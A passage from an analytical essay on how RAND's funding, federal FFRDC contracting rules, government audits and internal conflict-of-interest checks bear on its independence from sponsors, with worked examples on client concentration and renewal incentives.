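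Now suppose the dense district has five times as many serious fires. Adding up the extra distance over all the fires, the closures do 2.5 times as much harm there as in the other district. The recommendation therefore reverses depending on whether the person using the model chooses to judge closures by the average trip or by total harm. RAND's bombing studies had the same specification problem, but now the people who would be harmed by a wrong choice lived in the city.

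Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two epidemiologists, obtained the Institute's fire reports in 1973. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), they call its models pseudoscience and blame its recommendations in large part for the fires that destroyed much of the South Bronx in the 1970s. According to the trade magazine *Fire Engineering* (2012), the city cut 35 fire companies between 1972 and 1975 and reduced the crews of the remaining engines and ladder trucks, and the Wallaces found that the companies it cut generally came from areas with many fires.

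RAND's modelers rejected this. In their published reply, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, they complained that the Wallaces had been making the same allegations for more than three years and had not addressed the paper they claimed to criticize. Peter Kolesar, who worked on the project, later presented it as a success. In *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation* (2012), he looks for the factors behind the project's "high impact" so that others can repeat them. Green and Kolesar also credit the Institute with profoundly influencing how researchers model emergency services.

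The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because whether RAND's models influenced the city is a separate question from whether the closures were a mistake. The project's own report accounts for six of the 35 lost companies. The main question is how far the models also led to the other 29 closures, or whether the city would have made those cuts anyway to save money. Fires were already increasing before the closures, so the increase afterwards doesn't show that the closures caused it. A better test would compare neighborhoods that lost companies with similar ones that did not. But if RAND claims credit for the project's influence on the city, it should also accept some responsibility for the closures.

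The case suggests that a new kind of client does not necessarily make a research group more independent. The New York City-RAND Institute depended less on the Pentagon, but it had tied itself to one city's government. It advised that government on cuts that residents had not asked for and could not easily contest, whereas the Air Force could argue back when RAND recommended giving up its bases.

### RAND's income in 2025

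RAND's income has changed more in recent years than the federal share of its work. Its audited accounts list that income for the last two fiscal years.

| Income, $ millions | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | 426.5 | 426.2 | 77% |
| Contributions | 32.7 | 96.7 | 17% |
| Investment income and gains | 49.2 | 30.1 | 5% |
| Other | 2.3 | 2.7 | less than 1% |
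| Total | 510.7 | 555.7 | 100% |

Within the first row, $335.0 million came from agreements in which the payer bought a service, mostly ordinary contracts, and $91.2 million came mostly from grants. Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of RAND's US contract and grant revenue in 2025, up from 89 percent the year before. RAND also earns some contract revenue through subsidiaries in Europe and Australia, so the federal government provided at most about 71 percent of its total income ($392 million of $555.7 million).

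Contributions nearly tripled. They include gifts from individuals and foundations, some of which have paid for work on AI in recent years. Donors restricted the use of $71.9 million of the 2025 total. The other $24.7 million came without restrictions or for purposes that RAND fulfilled within the year. Gifts reduced the federal share of RAND's total income while the federal share of its contracts was rising. They also brought a new concentration of funding, because a single donor accounted for about 68 percent, or roughly $35 million, of the money that donors had promised but not yet paid at the end of the year.

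RAND's web page *How We're Funded* lists the funders whose projects were active in fiscal 2025 and totaled at least $100,000. They include the Air Force, the Army and the Navy, several offices under the Secretary of War (as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense), civilian agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Cancer Institute, dozens of state and local bodies, and governments including those of Japan, Denmark, Qatar and the United Kingdom. Universities and nonprofits make up much of the rest. Some of the universities are probably passing on part of their own federal grants.

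The list doesn't include amounts. It shows that the Danish defense ministry and the US Air Force both fund RAND, but not which pays more.

### What the reserve would buy

A research group can risk displeasing a client if it has enough money to survive losing that client's business. At the end of fiscal 2025, RAND had $251.5 million in net assets without donor restrictions (its assets minus its debts, excluding anything donors had reserved for a purpose). It spent $544.4 million that year, so these assets equal about five and a half months of spending.

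Not all of RAND's reserve is cash. Its buildings and equipment have a book value of $86.3 million, but they add very little to the reserve because RAND owes $84.9 million on its headquarters. The usable part is about $210 million in investments that its trustees have set aside and could release. Some of RAND's investments are in private funds, which it can sell only with the fund managers' consent.

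If a client that provided a fifth of RAND's income left and RAND kept all its staff, it would lose about $111 million a year, and the $210 million would last nearly two years. That is ample time to find other work or shrink in an orderly way. If the federal government stopped paying altogether, the same money would last a little over six months. RAND might have to stop spending it sooner, because the terms of its bonds require it to keep either enough income to cover its debt payments or a minimum amount of liquid assets. Its $75 million line of credit has the same terms, so RAND might not be able to borrow from it after losing that much income.

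RAND now uses its credit line and cash to cover its costs until clients pay, as it used the Ford Foundation's loan in 1948. RAND's clients owed it $70.8 million at the end of the year for work it had already done.

The reserve pays for less research than its size suggests. In 2025, RAND drew $10.7 million from the trustees' funds, or 2 percent of its expenses. RAND can spend this money on questions that no client has asked, but it does not have to.

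### How many clients does RAND have?

Economists use the effective number of clients, which measures concentration better than a simple count of clients. It is one divided by the sum of the clients' squared shares of income, and it gives the number of equal-sized clients that would produce the same concentration.

Suppose a group gets 60 percent of its income from one client and 10 percent from each of four others. The squared shares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, so the effective number of clients is 1 / 0.40 = 2.5, although the group has five. If each of the five paid 20 percent, the squares would add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, and the effective number would be 1 / 0.20 = 5. The measure gives most of its weight to large shares, which makes sense because losing a client that pays 60 percent would close most groups, while losing one that pays 10 percent usually would not.

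On this measure, RAND had about 1.1 clients when the Air Force supplied 95 percent of its outside funding, and at most 2.2 in 1959, even if all its other clients were tiny. The 2025 figure depends on what counts as a client. If the federal government, which supplied 71 percent of RAND's income, counts as one client, the effective number is at most about 2. If it counts as ten agencies that each supplied a tenth of that 71 percent, and the remaining funders were all small, the number would be about 20. RAND does not publish the amounts needed for an exact figure.

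Separate agencies can still change their minds together, which limits how much RAND could gain from having more of them as clients. The correlation between clients' decisions, *ρ*, is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. With *n* equal clients whose payments vary equally, total funding is as stable as it would be with *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) unrelated clients. If *ρ* is 0.5, funding from five clients is as stable as funding from about 1.7 unrelated ones, and twenty clients raise that figure only to 1.9. The figure can't exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 in this case. At that correlation, each agency after the first few adds almost no stability unless it would behave differently from the others.

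The right value of *ρ* depends on what RAND has found. When RAND concluded that Polaris was better than the Air Force's bombers, the Navy had good reason to be pleased and the Secretary of Defense could use the finding. When a question divides the agencies like this, they count as separate clients, and having many of them protects RAND. The same holds for a study of a single failing program, since an official at the National Cancer Institute is unlikely to care what RAND thinks of a fighter aircraft.

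When the whole government is committed to a policy, its agencies are one client, or close to it. This happened over Vietnam, when the military and the Secretary's staff were all fighting the war. Congress can also impose its view on every agency at once, as the Senate tried to do over surrender, and so can a president who controls both budgets and clearances. RAND's funders outside the federal government offer more protection then, but they provide only 8 percent of its US contract and grant revenue, which would not be enough to keep most of its current staff.

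An AI forecasting group that sold its work to five AI developers in equal shares would face a similar problem. Its effective number of clients would be 5 if the question was which developer had the best model. If it forecast that spending on AI was about to fall, all five would dislike the forecast, and if it was right, all five would have less money to buy the next one.

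## What do federal rules require of a research center like RAND?

Federal rules protect a government agency from its research center's other interests more than they protect the center from the agency. The rules are part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs how US agencies buy goods and services. They apply to RAND because it runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) for sponsoring agencies.

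RAND's *About NSRD*, a web page about its National Security Research Division, names RAND's four federally funded research centers. Project AIR FORCE works for the Air Force, the Arroyo Center for the Army, and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center for the Department of Homeland Security. The National Defense Research Institute has the most sponsors, including the office of the Secretary of War, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Pentagon's intelligence agencies.

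The government rewrote the FAR in 2025, and most agencies follow the rewrite, but the older text remains in the Code of Federal Regulations. *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison, shows that the main duties of an FFRDC are the same in both versions.

The FAR only briefly covers how a payer can influence research. It is a set of purchasing rules, and many of its clauses on FFRDCs protect private firms that want the same work.

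### Why an agency may set up a center

Under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a center must meet a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor its existing contractors could meet as effectively. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) also requires the agency to have enough expertise to evaluate the center's work objectively, keep costs reasonable, notify the White House science office, and define the center's mission clearly enough to separate its work from everyone else's. The head of the agency must approve.

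Congress also bars the Defense Department from spending its money on running a center that did not exist before June 1986 until the head of the agency has reported to Congress on the center's purpose and 60 days have passed. The same limit applies to the military services, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA when they use defense money.

Under these conditions, an agency that dislikes its center's findings can't quickly set up a more agreeable center, although it can still hire a consultant.

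The rules give the center less help in choosing its questions. An agency may give a center only work that fits the center's mission or special competence, but within those limits the sponsor picks the questions. In the 1950s RAND could start a project on limited wars without a request from the Air Force. The FAR neither forbids this nor gives a center the right to do it, so a center's freedom depends on how broadly the sponsor defined its mission and on what the contract will pay for.

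### Special access to data

The FAR gives a center access, "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship", to government data, suppliers' data (some of it proprietary), and the agency's staff and facilities. This access helps analysts test a sponsor's assumptions, as Albert Wohlstetter's team did in the bomber-base study.

However, the sponsor controls access, and the FAR provides no procedure for a center to follow if the sponsor withholds a file. The American command in Vietnam barred a RAND researcher from the country in 1971, and the FAR's current rules on FFRDCs would not prevent a similar decision.

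A center's access to data is also why the rules are strict about its other business. Suppose an engine maker gives the Air Force its cost data, and the Air Force passes them to Project AIR FORCE for a study. If the center could use the data to bid against the engine maker, the company would have good reason to stop sharing them. AI developers would have a similar worry about a forecasting group that had seen their unreleased models and also advised their rivals.

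### Independence from whom?

In return for its access, a center must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

The rule against organizational conflicts of interest protects the center's assumptions and findings from bias caused by an organization's other business. It would have ruled out RAND's first home at Douglas Aircraft. The rule on who may operate a center would not have, because it allows an industrial firm to run one if the center is autonomous or is an identifiable, separate unit of its parent, and Project RAND was already a separate division of Douglas in 1946.

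The duty of independence is harder to interpret because the FAR does not specify whom the center should be independent from. Even if that includes the sponsor, the duty falls on the center, and the sponsor judges whether the center has met it. The FAR's rules on FFRDCs include no protections like a ban on officials requesting changes to a finding, or a right for the center to publish an unclassified report if the sponsor raises no security objection within 60 days. An American sponsor could ask a center for substantial changes to its findings, as British departments often asked academics, without breaking these rules, unless the request made it impossible for the center to stay objective.

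The duty could still help a center. If an official presses a manager to soften a conclusion, she can reply that federal regulations require her to be objective, which is easier than refusing on her own authority. But if the official insists, the rules provide no appeal outside the sponsoring agency.

The duty of disclosure, too, serves the sponsor. It lets the agency find out about interests that might bias the center, but it gives the public no such right. The conditions for setting up a center apply the duty to the center's affairs "as an FFRDC", which may leave out its parent's other clients. RAND's National Security Research Division runs the National Defense Research Institute and also works for the State Department, allied countries' defense organisations and philanthropic foundations. A conflict of interest could easily start with one of those clients, so a sponsor that wanted to know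 about such conflicts would be wise to require their disclosure in writing.

### Publication

The FAR gives a center no right to publish. Under its general rules on research contracts, the contractor must deliver reports as a permanent record of the work, and agencies should share the results with the rest of the government and the private sector, subject to their policies on national security and data protection. This favors openness, but the word "should" leaves the decision to the agency, which may dislike the report.

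An agency could follow these rules and still release reports selectively, as the Pentagon did when it held back RAND's studies of limited nuclear war but quickly publicized Stephen Hosmer's study of Vietnam. The FAR sets no deadline for release and does not require an agency to explain a delay.

### The sponsoring agreement

The sponsor and the center must have a written agreement. *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* lists what the agreement or the sponsor's policies must cover: the center's mission, what happens to its assets and debts if the relationship ends, its reserves, competition with private firms, and work for anyone other than the sponsor.

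The agreement between a center and its sponsor must provide for identifying the center's retained earnings and for a plan to use and dispose of them. This protects the sponsor from unknowingly funding the center's savings. It does not guarantee the center any savings, and a sponsor that negotiates hard could keep them small, which would make it harder for the center to survive a quarrel with that sponsor. RAND is less exposed than an organisation that runs only an FFRDC, because it also has gifts, investments and other clients.

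The agreement must also bar the center from competing with outside firms for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. This protects the firms. It also protects the center's findings, because a center that can't bid to build a new missile-tracking program has less to gain from recommending one. The bar does not have to cover the center's parent or the parent's other subsidiaries, so RAND can compete for ordinary federal research contracts outside its centers. RAND's National Security Research Division draws its project teams from across RAND, so the same analyst might work for a center on one study and for another client on the next.

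The clause on other clients gives the sponsor the most power over the center. The agreement must state whether the center may accept work from anyone else and, if so, from whom and by what procedure. Under the FAR's general policy, a center can work for another agency only when the private sector cannot supply the work. The sponsor reasonably wants this control because it pays for the center's expertise and would not want the staff to be busy elsewhere or to depend on a rival agency.

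But a research group most needs other clients when it falls out with its main one. After the Air Force froze RAND's budget in 1959, RAND could look for work wherever it liked. An FFRDC in the same position would need permission from the sponsor it had fallen out with. RAND could still do the new work outside the center, but presumably without the special access that made the center's research valuable.

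### Renewal and termination

A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more after each review. The review covers whether the sponsor still needs the center, whether others could do the work, how well the center has done the work, whether its managers control costs, and whether the center still meets the conditions for an FFRDC.

Under the third of these, the sponsor assesses whether the center can stay objective and independent, respond quickly, keep its expertise current and understand the sponsor's needs. A center could score well on understanding the sponsor's needs because it had come to share the sponsor's opinions, and the sponsor is poorly placed to notice. In 1965 the Air Force had good reason to think that Leon Gouré's work on the Viet Cong was serving it well. The regulation does not require a sponsor to consult anyone outside the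 sponsoring agencies.

The five-year term gives a center some protection from its sponsor, but less as the review approaches. As an invented example, suppose the next term is worth $300 million, and an unwelcome report just before the review would raise the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.20 × $300 million = $60 million. Suppose also that this effect halves each year, as the offended officials move on or the report proves right. If the center delivers the report four years before the review, the added chance of losing the agreement is 0.20 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points, and the expected loss falls to $3.75 million. Any center whose sponsor's anger fades has the same incentive to raise awkward questions early in a term and put them off near the end. Yearly renewals would give less protection, because a center would never be more than a year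 from a review.

The head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision on whether to end the agreement, which also helps the center. A general whose program RAND has criticized can complain, but he can't end the agreement himself. Ending it is a drastic step, and a sponsor that wants to punish a center can more easily limit its funding. The FAR calls for "reasonable continuity" in the level of support, consistent with the agency's need for the center, but the agency decides how much it needs. The Air Force could have defended its 1959 freeze under that rule, particularly as its own budget was shrinking.

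If a sponsor decides to withdraw, it must tell the other agencies that use the center and give them a chance to take over. If none does, the center must close. Like having several clients, this rule protects a center mainly when agencies disagree. One department sponsors three of RAND's four centers.

### Trustees on contractors' boards

Federal rules also cover conflicts of interest among a center's trustees. *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, in the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR, bars the department from financing an FFRDC if any of its trustees also sits on the board of a profit-making company with a defense contract, unless the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy for trustees.

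Trustees have power over what an organisation studies. RAND's trustees, for example, ended its exclusively military focus. A trustee who also sat on a shipbuilder's board would have a reason to steer RAND away from studying whether the Navy needs fewer ships.

The exception allows that trustee to keep both positions if the department has approved the center's policy. The strength of the safeguard therefore depends on the policy, which might require him to leave the room when trustees discuss the Navy or only to declare his other seat. The rule also applies only to seats on company boards, so it does not cover a trustee who owns shares in a contractor, advises one for a fee, or recently retired from a senior job at the Pentagon. Yet a retired official may be more inclined than a shipbuilder to protect the department's policies.

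The rule began in the defense appropriations act for fiscal 1992, and Congress included similar sections in later acts. As long as Congress kept renewing it, the department could not cancel the rule by changing its own supplement.

### The 2025 rewrite

In April 2025 President Trump ordered that the FAR be made shorter and simpler. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which oversees the regulation, posted a new text for each part, and agencies adopted these texts through class deviations, which are orders to depart from the codified rules for a whole category of contracts. NARA, the agency that keeps the government's archives, directed its staff to use the new Part 35 from October 2025. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 35* directed the department's contracting officers to do the same from 1 February 2026. The department, under its new name, the Department of War,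 dates that deviation to December 2025 in *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*.

RAND's three defense centers therefore work under the rewrite. Its homeland security center probably does too, since the law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that nearly all federal agencies have adopted the Council's model texts. Some sponsoring agreements may still use the older wording, because they can run for five years.

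The rewrite moves the rules on FFRDCs from section 35.017 to a new subpart, 35.4. Most of the changes only simplify the language, but a few affect the content.

| Subject | Codified text | 2025 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Using special access to compete with private firms | "Not the Government's intent" | Centers "must not" do it |
| Work for other agencies | The sponsor is responsible for making sure that the work fits the center's mission | The work must still fit the mission, but the text no longer makes the sponsor responsible for this |
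| Autonomy | Applies to every kind of operator | The policy paragraph appears to apply it only to industrial firms, but the conditions for setting up a center still apply it to all |
| Notice of a new center | The agency follows notice rules in another part of the FAR | The agency gives at least 90 days' public notice and invites comments, unless a law requires it to set up the center |

The first change strengthens protection for private firms. The second could make it easier for a center to drift into work outside its mission, because it is less clear who should prevent this. None of the four changes gives a center more protection from its sponsor.

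The rewrite also dropped some general rules on research contracts. The old text advised agencies to leave contractors "freedom to exercise innovation and creativity". When a university or nonprofit did loosely defined research, its contract had to make it primarily responsible for the work, but also had to require the agency's approval before the researchers changed the subject, objectives or method. Researchers have lost some wording they could quote to a client who wanted to dictate the method. But the rules also no longer require a restriction that would have hindered a team like Wohlstetter's, which changed the Air Force's question. Agencies can still write either term into a contract.

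The rewrite is not yet permanent. On 18 September 2026 the Council proposed a formal rule for Part 35 and invited comments until 19 October, but gave no date for the final version. Another Wiley page, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), warns that the formal proposals have gone further than the temporary texts. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) lists the main changes to Part 35, which concern grants, competition and the evaluation of bids. None of these changes would limit a sponsor's power over a center's questions, findings or publications.

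## What did auditors find when they checked those rules?

Federal auditors have mostly found that research centers have rules against conflicts of interest, but that the departments supervising them often wrote vague rules or made little use of what the centers disclosed. The auditors did not try to determine whether sponsors had influenced the centers' findings.

Most of these audits came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and the Defense Department's Inspector General, the department's own auditor.

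### Work assigned without competition

The Defense Department does not hold a competition to choose the organisations that run its federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), and federal law allows these sole-source awards. The department's offices then assign projects to a center without asking anyone else to bid. Private consulting firms have long complained that they could do much of the work. Their trade association, the Professional Services Council, argues that officials often use the centers to avoid the paperwork of a competition.

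In 1991 a House committee directed the DoD Inspector General to examine the centers. *Contracting Practices for the Use and Operations of DoD-Sponsored Federally Funded Research* (1994) covers 229 projects worth $293.8 million that ten centers had under way in fiscal 1990 or 1991. The auditors asked the officials who had requested each project why they had chosen a center, and concluded that 223 of the projects lacked sufficient justification. The share would probably have been lower in a random sample, because the auditors favored projects that looked suitable for an ordinary contractor when selecting which to review.

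The department did not comment in time for the report. According to GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), its research director later called the auditors' standards extreme and unreasonable. The auditors had rejected reasons such as a center's familiarity with its sponsor's needs and its ability to respond quickly, which the director considered central to why centers exist. The objection has some merit, because the rules let an agency use a center for work that the center can do more effectively than anyone else. But a center becomes familiar with its sponsor by getting the work, so a firm that never gets any cannot catch up. About 30 percent of the officials told the auditors that ease and speed had influenced their choice.

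A sole-source award protects a center from more agreeable rivals, but it does not guarantee the center any projects. Defense officials quoted in GAO's *Federal Research* (2008) estimated that 97 percent of their centers' funding came from offices paying for particular projects. An office that disliked a center's last report can decline to order another.

Competition might not change much in practice. The Energy Department began opening its laboratory contracts to competition in the 1990s and had awarded 13 of them this way by 2008. Existing operators won two, were part of the winning group in eight and lost three. When the Department of Health and Human Services invited bids to run its cancer laboratory in 2001, only the existing operator applied.

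The Defense Department has kept its sole-source awards but justifies them more carefully. In 1996 GAO found that the reviews supporting renewals were extensive, though none included a formal market survey. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) found that officials had analyzed alternatives before awarding the 11 contracts then covering the department's ten centers. Some industry representatives still maintained that other organizations could provide similar support.

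### Fees

Besides repaying a center's costs, the department may pay it a management fee, which resembles a company's profit. The DoD Inspector General objected to $43 million of the $46.9 million in fees for fiscal 1992. The auditors concluded that the department should not have paid $11.6 million of the $43 million, and that the centers should have charged the other $31.4 million to overhead, the general costs that a contractor spreads across its projects.

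MITRE, a nonprofit that runs an engineering center, used fees for lavish entertainment and its officers' personal expenses. The Defense Contract Audit Agency judged only 11 percent of the fee spending it reviewed there for fiscal 1993 to be ordinary and necessary. But GAO explained that most of the $43 million had paid for independent research, meaning research that no contract required.

In 1996 the department moved independent research out of fees and into the costs that government accountants review. This made waste harder to hide and gave the government more oversight of the money a center could spend on questions its sponsor had not asked. The accountants were supposed to check only the costs, not the topics, but a center might still hesitate to bill its sponsor for a study the sponsor could find awkward.

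A fee can also reward a center for pleasing its sponsor. GAO reported in 2008 that the Energy Department had rated Sandia National Laboratories "outstanding" for fiscal 2007 and paid its operator $7.6 million of a possible $8.4 million in award fees. Such a fee mostly rewards technical success at a laboratory, but the sponsor of a center that produces policy studies could use it to pay more for reports it liked. The Defense Department generally avoids award fees, and in 2007 the Department of Homeland Security paid its study center a fixed fee of about 2 percent.

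### Trustees and other clients

The Inspector General also looked at the centers' boards. Every organisation running a center had a sponsor-approved policy on trustees' conflicts of interest, and every trustee had disclosed outside affiliations as the policy required. But for nine of the ten centers, the contracting officers, who manage the contracts, did not know what those affiliations were.

GAO reported in 1995 that the 141 people who served on the boards in fiscal 1993 had ties to 447 companies, 126 universities and 91 federal or military organisations. One trustee sat on the boards of two centers and had ties to four companies, including a leading weapons maker.

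The trustees' ties to the department's hundred largest contractors included 51 to companies and 77 to universities. The law on trustees did not apply to the universities. A tie to a university may be only a teaching post, but a trustee whose university receives large defense contracts has some reason to avoid offending the department. GAO's count does not show whether any trustee acted on that reason.

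In 1996 GAO found that the department had issued little guidance of its own on protecting the centers' objectivity and had left each sponsor to design the safeguards, which varied widely. MITRE's agreement committed it to avoid putting its staff in conflicted positions. The organisation that runs the Center for Naval Analyses required an annual conflict statement from every employee and could dismiss people who failed to report a conflict. The department considered the risk of bias low because nonprofits and universities ran its centers and had no shareholders to satisfy. It generally agreed with GAO's report, which described the problems but made no recommendations.

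Nonprofits may also have other clients to satisfy. About 32 percent of RAND's work at the time came from divisions outside its FFRDCs. The department had historically exercised little control over such work, but in 1996 it began letting sponsors review it. The work had to serve the national interest, not harm the center's performance, and create no real or apparent conflict of interest. Officials had already rejected MITRE's plan for an affiliate to take on commercial clients. MITRE's trustees then split the organisation in two and gave the new corporation its own board and officers. The two could not subcontract work to each other, so that staff and knowledge from defense projects would not pass to the new corporation.

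Sponsors could use this review to stop RAND from advising a weapons maker whose products its centers were evaluating. The review also let sponsors block work that RAND might need after a quarrel with them, as the clause on other clients in a sponsoring agreement did.

### Employees' outside interests

The department tightened its rules on employees after the president of one of its centers resigned amid criticism from Congress and the public over an apparent conflict of interest. A department lawyer then reviewed the rules at every center and judged them adequate, although they had not prevented this case, but recommended strengthening them. In January 2007 the department adopted a standard policy that covered gifts, outside activities and financial interests. It required yearly financial statements from anyone who could materially influence a center's findings.

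In 2008, GAO compared this policy with those of other departments. It studied eight of the 29 centers that Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services sponsored. It chose the eight for variety, so they don't represent all 29, and RAND ran none of them. All four departments had rules on organizational conflicts, but only Defense and Energy also specified which personal conflicts a center's policy must address. The company running Health and Human Services' cancer laboratory required about 20 percent of its employees to report possible conflicts and let the rest decide whether they had anything to report.

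GAO recommended that Homeland Security revise its policy and that Health review its own, and both agreed. GAO also recommended a forum where departments could share their oversight methods. Defense, Energy and Homeland Security accepted the idea, and Health said it would consider taking part.

GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) examined the Defense Department's five study centers, three of which RAND runs. GAO read the centers' policies, interviewed their staff and found that all five had rules incorporating key elements of the department's instructions. RAND's staff told the auditors that they screen people for each new project because analysts don't know in advance what they will work on during the year. RAND uses software that compares its areas of work with similar areas in the private sector and flags anyone who has not filed a conflict statement within a year.

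GAO gave examples of conflicts found through this screening. One RAND employee inherited shares during a project and sold them. Another left a project because a spouse worked commercially in the same field. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs another of the five centers, may waive an employee's holdings in a single company if they are worth less than $15,000.

This screening does not address the sponsor's own money. An analyst may own no shares and still depend on the Air Force for her next five projects. Those projects would probably matter more to her than $15,000 in shares, but a conflict form has no reason to cover them because it is meant to protect the Air Force. Defense officials told GAO that a sponsor's "degree of control" over a center's business affairs helps limit conflicts. That is true of conflicts with other clients, but not of an analyst's dependence on the sponsor.

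### Sponsors' ratings

Each year, sponsors also send questionnaires asking the offices that requested studies to rate the centers' work on qualities such as value, timeliness and technical quality. According to GAO's 2019 report, the Army described the ratings for RAND's Arroyo Center in fiscal 2010 to 2013 as overwhelmingly positive. The department described the National Defense Research Institute's ratings the same way.

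High ratings are good evidence that clients found the work useful, but poor evidence that it was independent. An office may give a high rating to a report that is right, flattering, or both, and a low rating to one that embarrasses the office, even if that report saves taxpayers money.

The reviews that decide whether to renew a center also rely on selected successes. The Air Force's 2015 review of Project AIR FORCE highlighted 28 of the 207 projects completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014, and an Air Force official told GAO that Project AIR FORCE had collected the examples itself. A sponsor would not learn from such a list how often the Air Force had ignored RAND's advice, or why.

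The department could have learned more by recording what happened to each recommendation. Neither the department nor the sponsors were doing this at the time of the 2019 audit, though the Navy was building a database to do so. Project AIR FORCE had started a tracking system in 2015, and a RAND representative said it helped demonstrate the center's value. Some defense officials cautioned that many useful studies offer options or background instead of recommendations. Even so, a record of rejected advice would help an outsider find studies where the center and its sponsor disagreed.

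GAO did find cases in which the department acted on criticism. A RAND study of cost overruns in weapons programs concluded that the department needed to re-examine the assumptions behind its estimates, and officials said the study contributed to changes in policy and training. RAND did the study for an office whose job was to find the causes of overruns, so the finding was probably less awkward for that office than for the program managers.

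GAO's 2022 audit found that no rule gave the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees all ten centers, access to the annual performance ratings. The office received sponsors' full reviews as rarely as every five years and otherwise relied on sponsors to share information voluntarily. Officials said they collected technical results each year but had met resistance when they asked for other information, such as spending on individual projects.

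GAO recommended that the department require sponsors to report on performance every year, and the department agreed. Three years later the change was still under review. GAO listed the recommendation as open as of June 2025, and the department planned to issue the new policy in fiscal 2025. The change would give the central office more information, but much of it would still be sponsors' opinions of their own centers.

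### What the auditors did not compare

The auditors examined policies, disclosures, trustees' affiliations, fees, justifications for sole-source awards and sponsors' ratings. None of these audits set out to compare a center's findings with what its sponsor wanted. GAO came closest in 2019, when it collected the reports from 22 projects, but it used them to learn why the department had chosen the centers and what it had done with the results.

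Congress requested the audits of 1994, 2008, 2019 and 2022, and the auditors' questions followed its members' main concerns, which were cost, waste and competition with private firms. Consulting firms that lose work to a center can complain through their trade association. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to complain when a center softens a finding, and the center's staff may not want to publicize it.

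A clean audit is therefore good evidence that a center has a conflict policy and a satisfied sponsor. Depending on the audit, it may also show that the center charged its costs correctly. But it is weak evidence that the center would tell its sponsor if a favored program were failing.

If auditors in 1966 had applied GAO's 2019 methods to Leon Gouré's work on the Viet Cong, they would have read RAND's conflict-of-interest policy, asked how RAND screened him for outside interests, and collected ratings, presumably high, from the offices that paid for his research. These methods would not have led them to the colleagues who objected to his conclusions.

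Auditors could run a better test, at least on finished studies. Congress sometimes orders a study of a program that the department would not have chosen to examine. Auditors could ask readers who don't know who requested each study to judge whether it supports the program, then compare the studies Congress ordered with those that program managers requested.

The test would need a larger sample than GAO's. Suppose that 50 percent of the managers' studies supported the program and 23 percent of Congress's did, the same gap as between the two groups in the survey of British academics. If auditors split GAO's 22 projects into two groups of 11, the standard error of the difference would be √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.23 × 0.77)/11), or about 20 percentage points, so a 27-point gap could easily be chance. With 50 studies in each group, the standard error would fall to about 9 points, and the same gap would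 be hard to dismiss as chance. According to GAO, two of the department's centers carried out 16 studies at Congress's request in fiscal 2008, so collecting 50 at that rate would take about three years.

Even a clear gap would need careful interpretation, because Congress tends to order studies of programs it already doubts. Auditors could reduce this problem by comparing studies of the same program, or of programs with similar records of delay and overspending. They could also ask each sponsor to record its expectations before a study began, then check how often the center contradicted those expectations.

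Classified work would be harder to include. GAO dropped two classified projects from its 2019 sample and left classified contract documents out of its 2022 audit. The test would also miss any study that a center decided not to propose.

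## How does RAND check its own studies, and what do the checks miss?

RAND checks its studies for conflicts of interest, weak reasoning and factual errors. The checks start before it accepts a project and sometimes continue after it publishes the report. They affect how researchers answer a question much more than which questions they study.

The stages are easiest to follow at the Arroyo Center, RAND's federally funded research center for the Army, because an Army regulation, *AR 5-21 RAND Arroyo Center* (2018), sets out the client's part in detail. Suppose, for example, that someone proposes a study of whether the Army should buy a new cargo drone.

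### Before the research begins

Either an Army office or RAND's managers can propose the drone study. RAND may do some preliminary analysis, but the study then needs a general or a senior civilian official as its sponsor. The sponsor and RAND agree on a summary of the work, including its methods, staff time and expected benefits. A committee of more than twenty senior Army leaders then approves the study as part of the center's yearly agenda. A sponsor with money can also add a study during the year if the office that manages the center agrees.

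The regulation does not prevent the general in charge of the drone program from sponsoring the study. He could make the best use of the answer, but he also has the most to lose if the drone is a poor buy.

RAND has to make sure its own researchers have no stake in the drone. Its *Research Integrity*, a web page on why readers should trust its work, lists staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure as defenses against conflicts of interest.

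### A conflict rule in detail

RAND's most detailed public rule on personal conflicts of interest covers health research funded by federal agencies such as the National Institutes of Health. The rule, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026), implements a federal regulation that RAND must follow to receive the funding.

Suppose an economist at RAND joins a proposal to study hospital prices for the federal agency that runs Medicare, and her husband owns $12,000 of shares in a hospital chain. She must disclose the shares before RAND submits the proposal, because the rule covers relevant shareholdings above $5,000 in her household. An administrator in her division compares her disclosures with the companies the study could affect, and repeats this every quarter during the project. If she has disclosed a stake in one of them, RAND's lawyers decide whether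 the shares could "directly and significantly" affect the design, conduct or reporting of the research.

If they could, RAND writes a plan to manage the conflict. It might disclose the shares in the report, appoint an independent monitor, move her to other parts of the study or require the couple to sell the shares. If she is one of the project's senior researchers, RAND must also tell the public, either on its website or by answering any request within five business days. RAND would name the hospital chain and give the value of the shares as a range, here $10,000 to $19,999.

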